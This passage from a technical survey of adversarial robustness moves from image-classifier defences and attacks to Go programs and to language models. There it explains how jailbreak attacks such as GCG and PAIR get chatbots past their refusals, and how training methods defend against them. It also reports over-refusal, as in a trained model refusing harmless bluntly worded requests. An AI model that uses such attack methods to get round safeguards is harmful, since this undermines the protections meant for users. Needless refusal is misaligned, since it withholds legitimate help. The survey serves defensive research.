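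Some of the reported progress may also come from better tuning. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) used an automated search to find the best combinations of clean and verified accuracy for each method. Most methods did better than their original papers had reported, and recent gains were smaller than claimed, especially at larger budgets. SABR was generally best when clean accuracy mattered most, and MTL-IBP was generally best when verified accuracy did. Systematic tuning in CTBench, a 2025 benchmark, had already raised verified accuracy, but Kaulen and colleagues found that it markedly lowered clean accuracy on some tests.

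### Randomized smoothing

Another approach gives guarantees for large networks without analyzing their units. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common answer. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter showed in 2019 that no change with an L2 norm below

$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the winning answer. Here σ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise, p is a lower limit on the probability that a noisy copy gets that answer, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Changing the image by a distance r shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. In the worst case, this lowers the winning probability from p to

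$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma\big)$$

which stays above one half as long as r is less than R. With a noise level of 0.25, which Jung and Szyller used for CIFAR-10, the formula gives these distances:

| Winning probability, at least | Guaranteed L2 distance |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 90% | 0.32 |
| 97.7% | 0.50 |
| 99.9% | 0.77 |

The method can only estimate the winning probability from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee comes with a confidence level, such as 99.9%. At that level, the sampling has at most a 0.1% chance of producing a guarantee that is too strong, which is different from an attacker having a 0.1% chance of success. If no answer has a clear enough majority, the method abstains.

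The guarantee applies only to the vote, so the underlying network may still be easy to fool when it runs once without noise. PGD training alone does not ensure a good vote, since a network that resists small chosen changes may still handle heavy random noise badly. Also in 2019, Hadi Salman and colleagues addressed this by applying adversarial training to the smoothed classifier. They searched for changes that would mislead the network on average across noisy copies of an image, then trained it on noisy versions of the altered images. This raised verified accuracy, which does not depend on the attack a tester chooses, above what training with noise alone had achieved.

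The method suits L2 budgets much better than L∞ budgets. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it an L2 distance of 1.74. If the network gave the same answer for all of 100,000 noisy copies, the guaranteed L2 distance at a noise level of 0.25 and 99.9% confidence would be only about 0.95. That covers L∞ changes of up to about 4.4/255. More noise would extend the guarantee but make the images harder to recognize.

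## Other kinds of perturbation and other kinds of attacker

Outside a benchmark, an attacker can exceed the training budget, concentrate the changes on a few pixels, or rotate the image. Such attacks show how much protection remains outside the training budget, though they cannot refute a claim about robustness within it. On MNIST, they also led researchers to a way PGD training can fail within its budget.

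### Just past the limit

Mądry and colleagues tested their networks with PGD at budgets above and below the one used in training. On MNIST, accuracy dropped sharply just above 0.3. In *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST* (2018), Schott, Rauber and colleagues measured the drop by running many attacks on the public challenge network and keeping the best result for each image. The network classified 88% of images correctly at 0.3 but only half at 0.34.

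Its first layer explains why. The layer has 32 filters, but after PGD training only three of them matter. Each looks at a single pixel, passes nothing on below a threshold, and rises steadily above it. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, give approximate formulas for the three filters in the contest's secret network, which produce these outputs:

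| Pixel value | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Filter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 (blank) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0 |
| 1.00 (full ink) | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.26 |

Most pixels in an MNIST image are blank. If an attacker with a budget of 0.3 raises them all to 0.30, the network's thresholding filters still block them, but at 0.35 they all start to get through. The network learned these thresholds during PGD training. They work because nearly all MNIST pixels are either blank or full ink, which is not true of photographs.

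It is less clear how much of the robustness comes from thresholding alone. Mądry and colleagues tried building the learned features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, and PGD fooled the resulting network on every test image. Schott and colleagues had more success by rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 before an otherwise ordinary network. For half of the images, this network withstood changes of up to 0.34, the same as with PGD training, but its accuracy at 0.3 was 64%, compared with 88% for PGD training. They describe PGD training as not much better than rounding. That is fair for the typical image, but the 24-point difference at 0.3, the size of change PGD training was meant to withstand, is large.

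PGD training also breaks down if the budget is much larger. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, retrained the MNIST network at budgets from 0.1 to 1.0. When trained at 0.3, the network was 91.14% accurate under the training attack. When trained at 0.4, it was 11.35% accurate on both clean and altered images. Since 1,135 of the 10,000 test images are 1s, the network had evidently learned to label every image a 1.

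They found the collapse understandable because changes of that size are plainly visible. But it was a failure of the training method, because some robustness at 0.4 is possible. The network that Tjeng and colleagues checked at that budget was trained on an upper limit instead of PGD examples, and it had a true robust accuracy of 51.02%.

On photographs, robustness declines more gradually. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) adversarially trained a range of ImageNet networks with a budget of 2/255. One of them, a DenseNet121, classified 63.5% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy under 20-step PGD was 33.3% at the training budget, 21.5% at 3/255 and 13.3% at 4/255.

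### Changes measured in other norms

Sharma and Chen objected to the MNIST contest's limit of 0.3 per pixel. They used the EAD attack, which keeps the L1 and L2 norms of a change small but doesn't limit its L∞ norm, so it tends to alter fewer pixels more strongly. They computed the changes on three ordinary networks and transferred them to the PGD-trained one. The table gives the success rates on 1,000 test images and the average size of the successful changes.

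| Attack | Success rate | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAD, low confidence setting | 39.9% | 19.2 | 2.6 | 0.80 |
| EAD, higher confidence setting | 94.5% | 34.3 | 4.2 | 0.97 |
| PGD | 99.9% | 270.5 | 13.3 | 0.80 |

The first and last rows have the same L∞ size, but the PGD images look far noisier, which is good evidence that the L∞ norm alone is a poor measure of visible distortion. It is weaker evidence against the network, because the attack that succeeded 94.5% of the time made changes with an L2 norm of about 4, which Mądry and colleagues thought could confuse people too.

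Schott and colleagues found smaller changes that fooled networks. They measured the size of the change needed to fool each of three networks on half of the test images. One of their measures of size was the L0 norm, which is the number of pixels changed.

| Norm | Ordinary network | PGD-trained network | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| L2 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| L0 | 9 pixels | 4 pixels | 22 pixels |

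L∞ training made the network about four times as hard to fool in the L∞ norm and slightly harder to fool in L2, but easier to fool in L0 than a network with no defense. ABS, which Schott and colleagues designed, learns a separate model of how each digit looks and picks the digit whose model best explains the image. It did better than the L∞-trained network in L2 and L0, but its accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.3 was only 8%. A preliminary version for CIFAR-10 classified just 54% of clean images correctly.

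Mądry and colleagues had reached a more favorable conclusion about the L2 norm. Using PGD, they reported that the MNIST network kept quite good accuracy even at an L2 budget of 4.5. In their plot, fooling the network on half of the images took a change of more than 5. Schott and colleagues reduced that to 1.4 with the Boundary Attack, which uses no gradients. It starts from an image that the network already gets wrong and moves toward the original, keeping only steps that leave the answer wrong.

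### How thresholds hide the gradient

Tramèr and Boneh traced this error to the thresholds in the first layer. An L2 budget of 2 lets an attacker fill in up to four blank pixels completely, which takes them well past the threshold. At the start of the attack, however, the three filters output zero for every blank pixel and their gradients are also zero, so PGD can't use the gradients to choose which pixels to fill in. This doesn't affect an attack that uses only the network's predictions.

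Few pixels can cross a threshold under an L∞ budget of 0.3, so the loss stays smooth and PGD works well. This improves on Li and colleagues' explanation, which attributed PGD's failure in the L2 norm to small gradients. Small gradients alone would not explain why PGD seems close to optimal on the same network in the L∞ norm.

The next table compares three MNIST networks at an L2 budget of 2. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the network classified it correctly under every L2 attack.

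| Trained against | PGD | Boundary Attack | All L2 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ attack | 78.1% | 14.0% | 11.3% |
| L2 attack | 74.7% | 81.7% | 71.8% |
| Worst of L∞, L1 and L2 attacks | 75.7% | 59.7% | 56.0% |

The L∞-trained network was not trained for L2 robustness, and Tramèr and Boneh call it somewhat unfair to accuse it of overfitting. But the comparison between the first two rows is troubling. The L∞-trained network does better under L2 PGD than the network trained against L2 PGD, so learning thresholds would have lowered the second network's training loss while destroying most of its robustness. The training objective did not rule this out. The optimization happened to find a different solution, which had a higher training loss but was much more robust.

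Training on all three norms worked less well. For each image, the program ran an attack in each norm and trained on the result with the highest loss. The network learned thresholds that resisted the L∞ attack, but they also kept the L2 attack used in training from finding the network's weaknesses. PGD overstated the network's L2 accuracy by nearly 20 points. Accuracy was 52.4% against an attacker who could choose any of the three norms.

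This is a direct counterexample, within the threat model used in training, to the idea that training on a strong multi-step attack prevents gradient masking. It involves a combination of norms on MNIST, where thresholds are unusually effective. The effect did not appear in the same experiments on CIFAR-10, where gradient attacks in the L1 norm reduced an L∞-trained network's accuracy to below 20%, while a gradient-free attack left it at 52.7%.

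### The price of covering several norms

On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh used an L∞ budget of 4/255 and an L1 budget of about 7.8. They tested each network on 1,000 images:

| Trained against | L∞ attacks | L1 attacks | Attacker chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ attack | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| L1 attack | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Worse of the two | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

A network that matched both specialists could score up to 66.2% in the last column, about five points more than the network trained against both norms. Training time also grows in proportion to the number of attacks. The network trained against both reached 100% accuracy on its training images, which suggests that it could fit both kinds of change but did not learn features that carried over to new images. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), which proposes another way to train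 on several norms, suggests that random restarts might lower these figures. However, Tramèr and Boneh report using 20 restarts for PGD on CIFAR-10 and 40 on MNIST.

They also proved that the conflict is unavoidable for some data. Suppose each input has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature that usually equals the label, and 10,000 weak features. Each weak feature is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.02 or −0.02, depending on the label. A single weak feature is almost useless, but the sum of all 10,000 averages 200 or −200 with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the correct label 97.7% of the time.

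An L∞ change of 0.04 can shift every weak feature and make their sum look like that of the opposite label, while hardly affecting the strong feature. An L1 change of 2 can reverse the strong feature but moves the sum by no more than 2. When the strong feature indicates +1 and the weak ones indicate −1, the input could be a +1 after the L∞ attack or a −1 after the L1 attack, and no classifier can tell which. The accuracies under the two attacks therefore add up to at most 100%, so their average is no better than guessing.

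Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that real images may not resemble this model. The conflict seems much milder on CIFAR-10, since one network kept over 60% accuracy against both attacks.

### Rotations and shifts

Rotating a photograph slightly changes nearly every pixel, but the photograph still looks the same to a person. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) let an attacker rotate MNIST and CIFAR-10 images by up to 30 degrees and shift them by up to 3 pixels in each direction. The attacker chooses only three numbers, the angle and the two shifts, so they could try a grid of 775 combinations on each image. They compared this search with 200 steps of PGD on the same numbers and with the most damaging of ten random choices.

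| Network | Clean | PGD | Ten random tries | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.3% | 79.8% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, L∞-trained | 98.7% | 81.2% | 51.2% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6% | 62.7% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞-trained | 80.2% | 33.2% | 19.4% | 6.0% |

On MNIST, L∞ training made the network much more vulnerable to rotations and shifts. Shifts account for most of the difference. When the attacker could only shift images, the ordinary network kept 89.8% accuracy and the L∞-trained one kept 34.1%. With rotations alone, the two networks had nearly equal accuracy. On CIFAR-10, L∞ training helped slightly against the full grid of rotations and shifts, but neither network was very robust.

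PGD was the weakest of the three attacks in every row. Plots of the loss against angle and position showed many low peaks, and on MNIST also large flat areas, so following the gradient often failed to reach a high loss. Mądry, who also worked on this study, had found that PGD's end points all had similar losses under an L∞ budget. That regularity evidently does not hold for every set of changes an attacker might use.

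Adversarial training still helped when it used a suitable attack. Engstrom and colleagues trained on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts, which made training about six times slower. Accuracy under the grid search rose to 97.3% on MNIST and 69.2% on CIFAR-10. Training over a slightly wider range and taking a vote across several randomly transformed copies of each image raised the CIFAR-10 accuracy to 81.5%.

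An attacker can also combine methods. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network on both L∞ changes and rotations with shifts, and its accuracy was 65.7% when the attacker could use only one of them on each image. When the attacker could use part of each budget on the same image, accuracy fell to 56.0%. On MNIST, it fell from 83.8% to 62.6%. Mixing L∞ and L1 changes on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%.

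### Attacks that training never included

A defender cannot train against every attack in advance. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) therefore tested networks on attacks not used in training. Besides L1 changes, they used elastic warping, changes to an image's compressed JPEG form, and artificial fog, snow and texture noise. Each attack used gradients to find the most harmful version, for example by adjusting the brightness of individual snowflakes.

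The score covers six sizes of change and compares a network's accuracy under an attack with the best accuracy achieved by training specifically against that attack. A score of 100 means the network did equally well. The results are for 100 ImageNet classes.

| L∞ training budget | Clean accuracy | Score, L∞ attack | Average score, six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
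| 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

L∞ training with a budget of 4/255 tripled the score on unforeseen attacks, so some of its protection carries over. Larger budgets improved L∞ robustness but reduced protection against unforeseen attacks. L2 training did better, with a best score of 50.7 and a clean accuracy of 76.8%. According to the table, the protection is real but less than half of what training on each attack would provide. Kang and colleagues' conclusion that existing defenses give little robustness to unforeseen attacks is therefore stronger than the table supports.

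In an expanded version of the paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues used eight attacks on the full ImageNet dataset and reported the unweighted average of the eight accuracies. They also checked with human participants that the altered images still showed the same things. The last column of the table gives each network's accuracy under the attack that lowered it most.

| Network | Clean | L∞ attack, 4/255 | Average of eight | Worst of eight |
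|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, L∞ training | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50, L2 training | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 0.3% |
| ViT-base, L∞ training | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% | 8.1% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, no adversarial training | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.2% |

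DINOv2 had the highest average, although it had no adversarial training. Kaufmann and colleagues infer that general progress in computer vision has improved robustness to unforeseen attacks, and that this robustness does not require L∞ robustness. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method, since the networks also differ in size and training data. Among the three networks that share the ResNet-50 design, adversarial training raised the average by 8 to 12 points.

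Average accuracy across the attacks also overstates security, because a real attacker would choose the most effective one. The ConvNeXt-V2 network, for example, failed on every image under the JPEG attack. All eight attacks also rely on PGD to choose their settings, and PGD did so badly with rotations and shifts that the true accuracies could be considerably lower.

Perceptual adversarial training is more general. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) replaces the pixel norms with LPIPS, a distance that compares two images by their features inside a trained neural network. The attack in training may make any change that keeps this distance small, whether it brightens, warps or blurs the image. The paper argues that these changes closely approximate the full set that people wouldn't notice, and reports that the defense carries over to kinds of attack not used in training. However, the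 defense depends on the accuracy of LPIPS. If LPIPS rates a harmless-looking change as large, training won't cover it. An attacker might also be able to exploit errors in the neural network that computes LPIPS.

### Which attacks matter in practice

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Justin Gilmer and colleagues (2018) questioned whether real attackers need to make only small changes. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign could knock the sign over instead of painting a subtle pattern on it. They asked researchers to start with a plausible attacker and base the rules on what that attacker can do. In many cases, the altered input need not resemble any original, as long as it serves the attacker's purpose.

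Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues (2023) made a related case in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. Their phishing study, described in the first section, shows that simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring images can evade a deployed commercial detector. It does not show that nobody uses gradients, because the sample contained only webpages that the detector had marked as uncertain. A stronger attack could have made the detector misclassify a page with high confidence, which would have kept that page out of the sample.

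Kang and colleagues mention online advertising as another example. Advertisers alter the pixels of their ads to get past ad blockers trained only on the previous generation of ads. Here the defender sees each new method only after the attacker has used it, so robustness to new kinds of attack matters more than robustness within a fixed perturbation budget.

Defenders of small-budget research do not claim that real attackers obey an L∞ limit. Mądry and colleagues described robustness to a well-defined class of attackers as a "stepping stone" and named better measures of visual similarity as a goal for later work. A fixed budget also makes progress measurable. Anyone can check whether an altered image exceeds the budget, two laboratories can compare their results, and a verifier can sometimes prove that no attack within the budget exists. Nobody has defined which phishing pages count as valid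 attacks precisely enough to allow similar checks, comparisons or proofs.

The other defense is Carlini and colleagues' argument that a robust system must at least withstand small changes. This is correct for the worst case, and DINOv2's results do not contradict it because they are averages over other attacks. But a real attacker may be unable to find the harmful small change, particularly without access to the network. In that case, a system can fail this minimum test and still resist attacks in use, so how much the argument matters in practice depends on how well attackers can do without the network's gradients.

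### Attackers without access to the gradients

Some attacks need no gradients and only a few queries to the network. Engstrom and colleagues fooled both CIFAR-10 networks on most images by trying ten random rotations and shifts of each image.

Mądry and colleagues tested transfer attacks, which rely on a substitute network, on CIFAR-10 with seven-step PGD and a budget of 8/255. When they attacked their PGD-trained network directly, its accuracy was 50.0% (the better-known figure of 45.8% is for 20 steps). When they computed the changes on an independently trained copy, it was 64.2%. Hiding the weights therefore saved about 14 points in a fair comparison, not 18. The choice of substitute made a larger difference:

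| Substitute network | Accuracy of PGD-trained target | Accuracy of ordinary target |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 87.3% | 95.2% |
| Ordinary, same size | 86.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, smaller | 86.4% | 10.9% |
| PGD-trained, same size | 64.2% | 79.7% |
| PGD-trained, smaller | 72.1% | 79.1% |

Perturbations computed on an ordinary network barely affected the PGD-trained target. A defender who tested only with ordinary substitutes would have found almost complete protection, but an attacker with a PGD-trained substitute could have been much more successful. PGD-trained substitutes did poorly against the ordinary target, so neither kind of substitute was better against both targets.

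Awad and colleagues reached a different conclusion on ImageNet. They adversarially trained 36 network designs and used some of them in the transfer test, with four small designs as substitutes and eight larger ones as targets. They used each of these designs both with and without adversarial training. They altered 2,000 images with a budget of 16/255, using an attack that averages gradients over progressively darker copies of an image. They chose this attack because its perturbations transfer well between designs. The table gives the average accuracy of the targets.

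| Substitute | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Here, the adversarially trained substitutes were more effective against both kinds of target. Awad and colleagues warn that each developer who releases an adversarially trained network makes other people's networks easier to attack. They suggest that adversarial training leads different networks to rely on the same meaningful parts of an image. For a photograph of an ostrich, one adversarially trained network relied mostly on the head, body and legs, while an ordinary one relied on feather texture and patches of background. Changes that disrupt shared features would then transfer between networks. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a few example images.

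The result for adversarially trained targets agrees with the 2017 experiments, but the result for ordinary targets reverses them. Different training budgets may explain the reversal. Mądry and colleagues trained and attacked at 8/255, whereas Awad and colleagues trained at 2/255 and attacked at 16/255. Lightly trained networks may still share many features with ordinary ones, so their adversarial examples would work better on both. The 13.2% accuracy is weak evidence about robustness within the training budget, since direct attacks had already reduced DenseNet121 to 8.1% at 5/255.

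Both experiments support the advice of Carlini and colleagues to run transfer tests from a substitute as similar as possible to the defended network. For an adversarially trained target, this means an adversarially trained substitute. Attackers do not have to train their own, because many researchers publish the weights of their robust networks.

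## Adversarial training in game-playing and language models

An attacker can make any legal move against a Go program or send any text to a chatbot. These attacks don't have to stay close to an original input, so a small perturbation budget doesn't describe what a defense must withstand. Researchers have tried adversarial training in both settings, using attacks very different from PGD.

### Go programs and the ring attack

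In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself. Before each move, it uses a neural network to guide a search through possible continuations. Search is measured in visits, and 64 visits per move are enough for superhuman play.

In 2023 Tony Wang and colleagues trained an attacker that won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo that used 4,096 visits per move. The attacker plays badly and loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting it to build a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounding the ring. KataGo does not detect the danger in time. People can learn to carry out this attack and to defend against it.

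In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses for Go programs. They considered Go a favorable case for robustness because the programs play far better than people and an attacker has few possible moves each turn. A Go program also always faces an opponent trying to beat it, so making it robust need not weaken its ordinary play.

The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights or gradients. It trained its own network by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo and learning only from its own moves. Because the attack didn't use KataGo's gradients, masking them would not have stopped it.

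The defenses worked as follows:

- KataGo's developer added hand-written ring positions to the training games, starting in December 2022. At first 0.08% of the games began from such positions, and later a few tenths of a percent did.
- Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. In each defense round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself.
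- They also trained a new program with a vision transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small areas. This was a change of design, without adversarial training.

The researchers then trained new attackers against each defended program. More search visits make a program harder to beat, so the win rates depend on how many visits it is allowed.

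| Program | Attacker | Program's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defense | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Another ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
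| Nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | The same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The added positions stopped the original attacker completely, but not its successors. One successor exploited a different weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. KataGo made this mistake even though its network receives an input that marks such forbidden moves. In February 2024 the developer added examples of the new attacks to the training games, and Tseng and colleagues trained the attacker that beat the May version.

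The nine-round defense gave partial protection. Each new version of KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the attacker it trained on. The separately trained attacker used less than 5% as much compute as the defended program and beat it easily at 512 visits, but rarely won at 4,096. The attacker from the last round, which used 26% as much compute, still won 42% of its games at the highest visit setting.

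The transformer also lost games, so convolutional networks alone are unlikely to cause the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play may be responsible, because a program that plays only copies of itself is unlikely to explore unusual positions.

"Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?" concludes that none of the defenses it tested withstood newly trained attackers, although defending against any fixed attack took little compute. It suggests that training on a much larger collection of attacks might work. In its nine rounds of adversarial training, however, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to resist them.

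Because each attacker took so much compute to train, the Go defense had only nine to learn from. PGD training uses far more attacks, so the Go defense approximated the min-max objective much more crudely, and its failure is weak evidence against that objective. But most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring that hardly differ to a human player, which shows that KataGo had learned to handle particular rings without learning the general rule.

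### Why gradients are less useful for text

A large language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Developers fine-tune chatbots (train them further) to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer such a request anyway.

Distance is hard to define for text. NIST (2025) gives the example of a chatbot that blocks a forbidden word but not a picture of the same word made from keyboard characters. The two prompts mean the same thing but share almost no text. A limit on changed characters would exclude this attack, and a limit on changes in meaning would include it, but changes in meaning are difficult to measure.

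Text is also discrete. An attacker can make a pixel slightly darker, but can only change a token by replacing it with a different one. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the loss has a gradient with respect to those numbers. The gradient shows which small change to the embedding would help the attack, but the attacker has to switch to the embedding of another real token, where the gradient may no longer be accurate.

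For a simple illustration, suppose that each embedding is a single number e, that the current token has e = 0, and that the attacker wants to lower the loss (e − 1)². The gradient at the current token is −2, which gives these predictions for three possible replacements:

| Token | e | Loss predicted from the gradient | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A | 0.8 | −0.60 | 0.04 |
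| B | 2.5 | −4.00 | 2.25 |
| C | −1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

Following the gradient would mean choosing B, which would make the attack worse. PGD would avoid this mistake by taking a small step and computing a new gradient, but it can't do that here because no token exists at e = 0.1. An attack on text must therefore use the gradient to pick candidate replacements and then test them.

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the best-known attack of this kind, adds a string of tokens to the end of a prompt and improves it by such trial and error. With 32,000 tokens to choose from, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) counts 5 backward passes, which compute gradients, and 2,565 forward passes in five GCG steps, so nearly all the computation goes into checking candidate strings picked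 using the gradient.

A failed GCG attack is even weaker evidence of robustness than a failed PGD attack on an image classifier, because GCG searches only a tiny part of what an attacker could write, and its gradient is a poor guide even within that part.

### Training on optimized text

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, introduced a standard test of whether language models refuse harmful requests, along with a training method called Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2). A complete GCG attack took about 20 minutes per prompt on one graphics processor, too long to repeat for every training example. R2D2 saves time by keeping a pool of partly optimized prompts and continuing to improve them as the model changes:

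1. The program starts with 180 prompts, each paired with a harmful answer that the attack tries to produce.
2. Before each weight update, it picks 8 prompts at random and runs 5 GCG steps on each against the current model.
3. It adjusts the weights to make the harmful answers less likely and a fixed refusal more likely. It also trains on ordinary conversations so that the model stays useful.
4. After every 50 updates, it resets 20% of the prompts to keep the pool varied.

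For a prompt x with harmful answer t and refusal r, the training loss is

$$-\log\big(1-f_\theta(t \mid x)\big) \;-\; \log f_\theta(r \mid x) \;+\; L_{\text{SFT}}$$

where f is the probability that the model gives an answer and the last term is the usual loss on ordinary conversations. Over the full run of 500 updates, each place in the pool receives about 110 GCG steps on average.

Mazeika and colleagues applied R2D2 to Mistral 7B. GCG succeeded against the resulting model on 5.9% of harmful requests, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% for Llama 2 13B Chat, the most resistant of the other models. The R2D2 model also resisted every attack in the test better than Zephyr 7B, a similar model without adversarial training. It scored 6.0 on a test of conversational ability, compared with 6.5 for another version of Mistral 7B.

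The improvement was smaller for attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request after seeing the target's replies. When Xhonneux and colleagues retested the R2D2 model on 40 harmful requests, PAIR succeeded on 40% of them.

PAIR, which doesn't use gradients, thus did much better than GCG, which does. For an image classifier, this would be a warning sign of gradient masking. The comparison is less clear here because PAIR can rewrite the whole request, while GCG only adds to it. Mazeika and colleagues also found that GCG could not reach a low loss on the R2D2 model. This could be because the model was robust or because its gradients had become a worse guide for the attack.

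The retest also found that the R2D2 model refused the harmless request "Tell me a story" but answered when the user asked politely. The harmful requests in its training data were mostly blunt commands, and the model had evidently learned to refuse blunt phrasing as well as harmful content. It also answered some harmful requests when they were worded politely. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed the same problem in their own models, though these refused far fewer harmless requests.

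The original usefulness tests could easily miss this because many standard tests present questions without the chat formatting that safety tests include. A model can therefore refuse nearly everything in conversation and still score well on both usefulness and safety tests.

### Training on changes to embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues avoided the search over text by attacking the embeddings directly. In their method, CAT, the attack changes the embedding of each token in a harmful request. CAT limits the L2 norm of each change to 5% to 10% of the average embedding norm, depending on the model. Most of the resulting embeddings do not correspond to any real token, but PGD can search among them easily.

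For each harmful request, CAT takes ten gradient steps to find changes that make a particular harmful answer more likely. It then updates the weights to lower

$$-\log f_\theta(r \mid x+\delta) \;+\; \log f_\theta(t \mid x+\delta)$$

so that the refusal r becomes more likely than the harmful answer t even after the change. Like R2D2, it also trains on ordinary conversations. A variant called CAPO does without these and instead limits how far the model's preferences may move from those of the original model.

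Xhonneux and colleagues' method takes 20 passes through the model to attack one training example, while R2D2 takes 2,570, about 128 times as many. Over a whole training run, they report that R2D2 needs at least 299 times as much computation. They base this figure on 2,000 updates for R2D2, but Mazeika and colleagues describe a run of 500.

A model that resists these small changes will not necessarily resist new text. Replacing one token with another moves the embedding 14 to 28 times as far as the budget allows, if the two embeddings are of average length and at right angles. The budget also does not cover adding tokens to the end of a prompt. Any protection against text attacks therefore has to come from the model generalizing beyond its training.

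In the experiments, adversarial training often protected models against text attacks. On Zephyr 7B, PAIR succeeded on 10% of requests after CAT, compared with 40% for the R2D2 model. None of the main text attacks succeeded on the small model Phi-3-Mini after CAPO training, though zero successes in 40 test requests is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 7% at 95% confidence. PAIR still worked well against Phi-3-Mini and Mistral 7B after CAT.

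In a control experiment, the same fine-tuning without changes to the embeddings did not improve robustness, which suggests that the attack was responsible for the gains. Training with one attack step instead of ten worked about as well, with no sign of the catastrophic overfitting that often ruins one-step training of image classifiers.

Xhonneux and colleagues also reported a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. Their p-value of 0.0075 is what a correlation that strong would produce with only four models. Both attacks rely on gradients, so the correlation does not show that models that resist embedding attacks will also resist a person or another language model rewriting the request.

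### Training on changes to internal activations

Latent adversarial training applies the attack deeper inside the model, to the activations, which are the long lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, expected activations to represent more general ideas than embeddings do. An attack on the activations might therefore resemble many different prompts at once.

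Their version works as follows:

1. The program runs the model on a harmful request, for which it has both a refusal and a harmful answer.
2. PGD searches for changes to the activations at four layers that make the harmful answer more likely. Each layer has its own L2 budget, and only activations at the positions of the request may change.
3. With these changes in place, the program adjusts the weights to favor the refusal.
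4. Further training on harmless conversations, or a penalty for departing from the original model's answers to them, limits the side effects.

Earlier versions of the method only made the correct answer less likely. Targeting a specific harmful answer worked about as well against some attacks and much better against others.

The table shows results for Llama 3 8B. Refusal training fine-tunes the model on the same kind of requests without attacks. The last column adds attacks on embeddings and activations. Except in the last row, each figure is the share of attacks that succeeded.

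| Test | Original model | Refusal training | With both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
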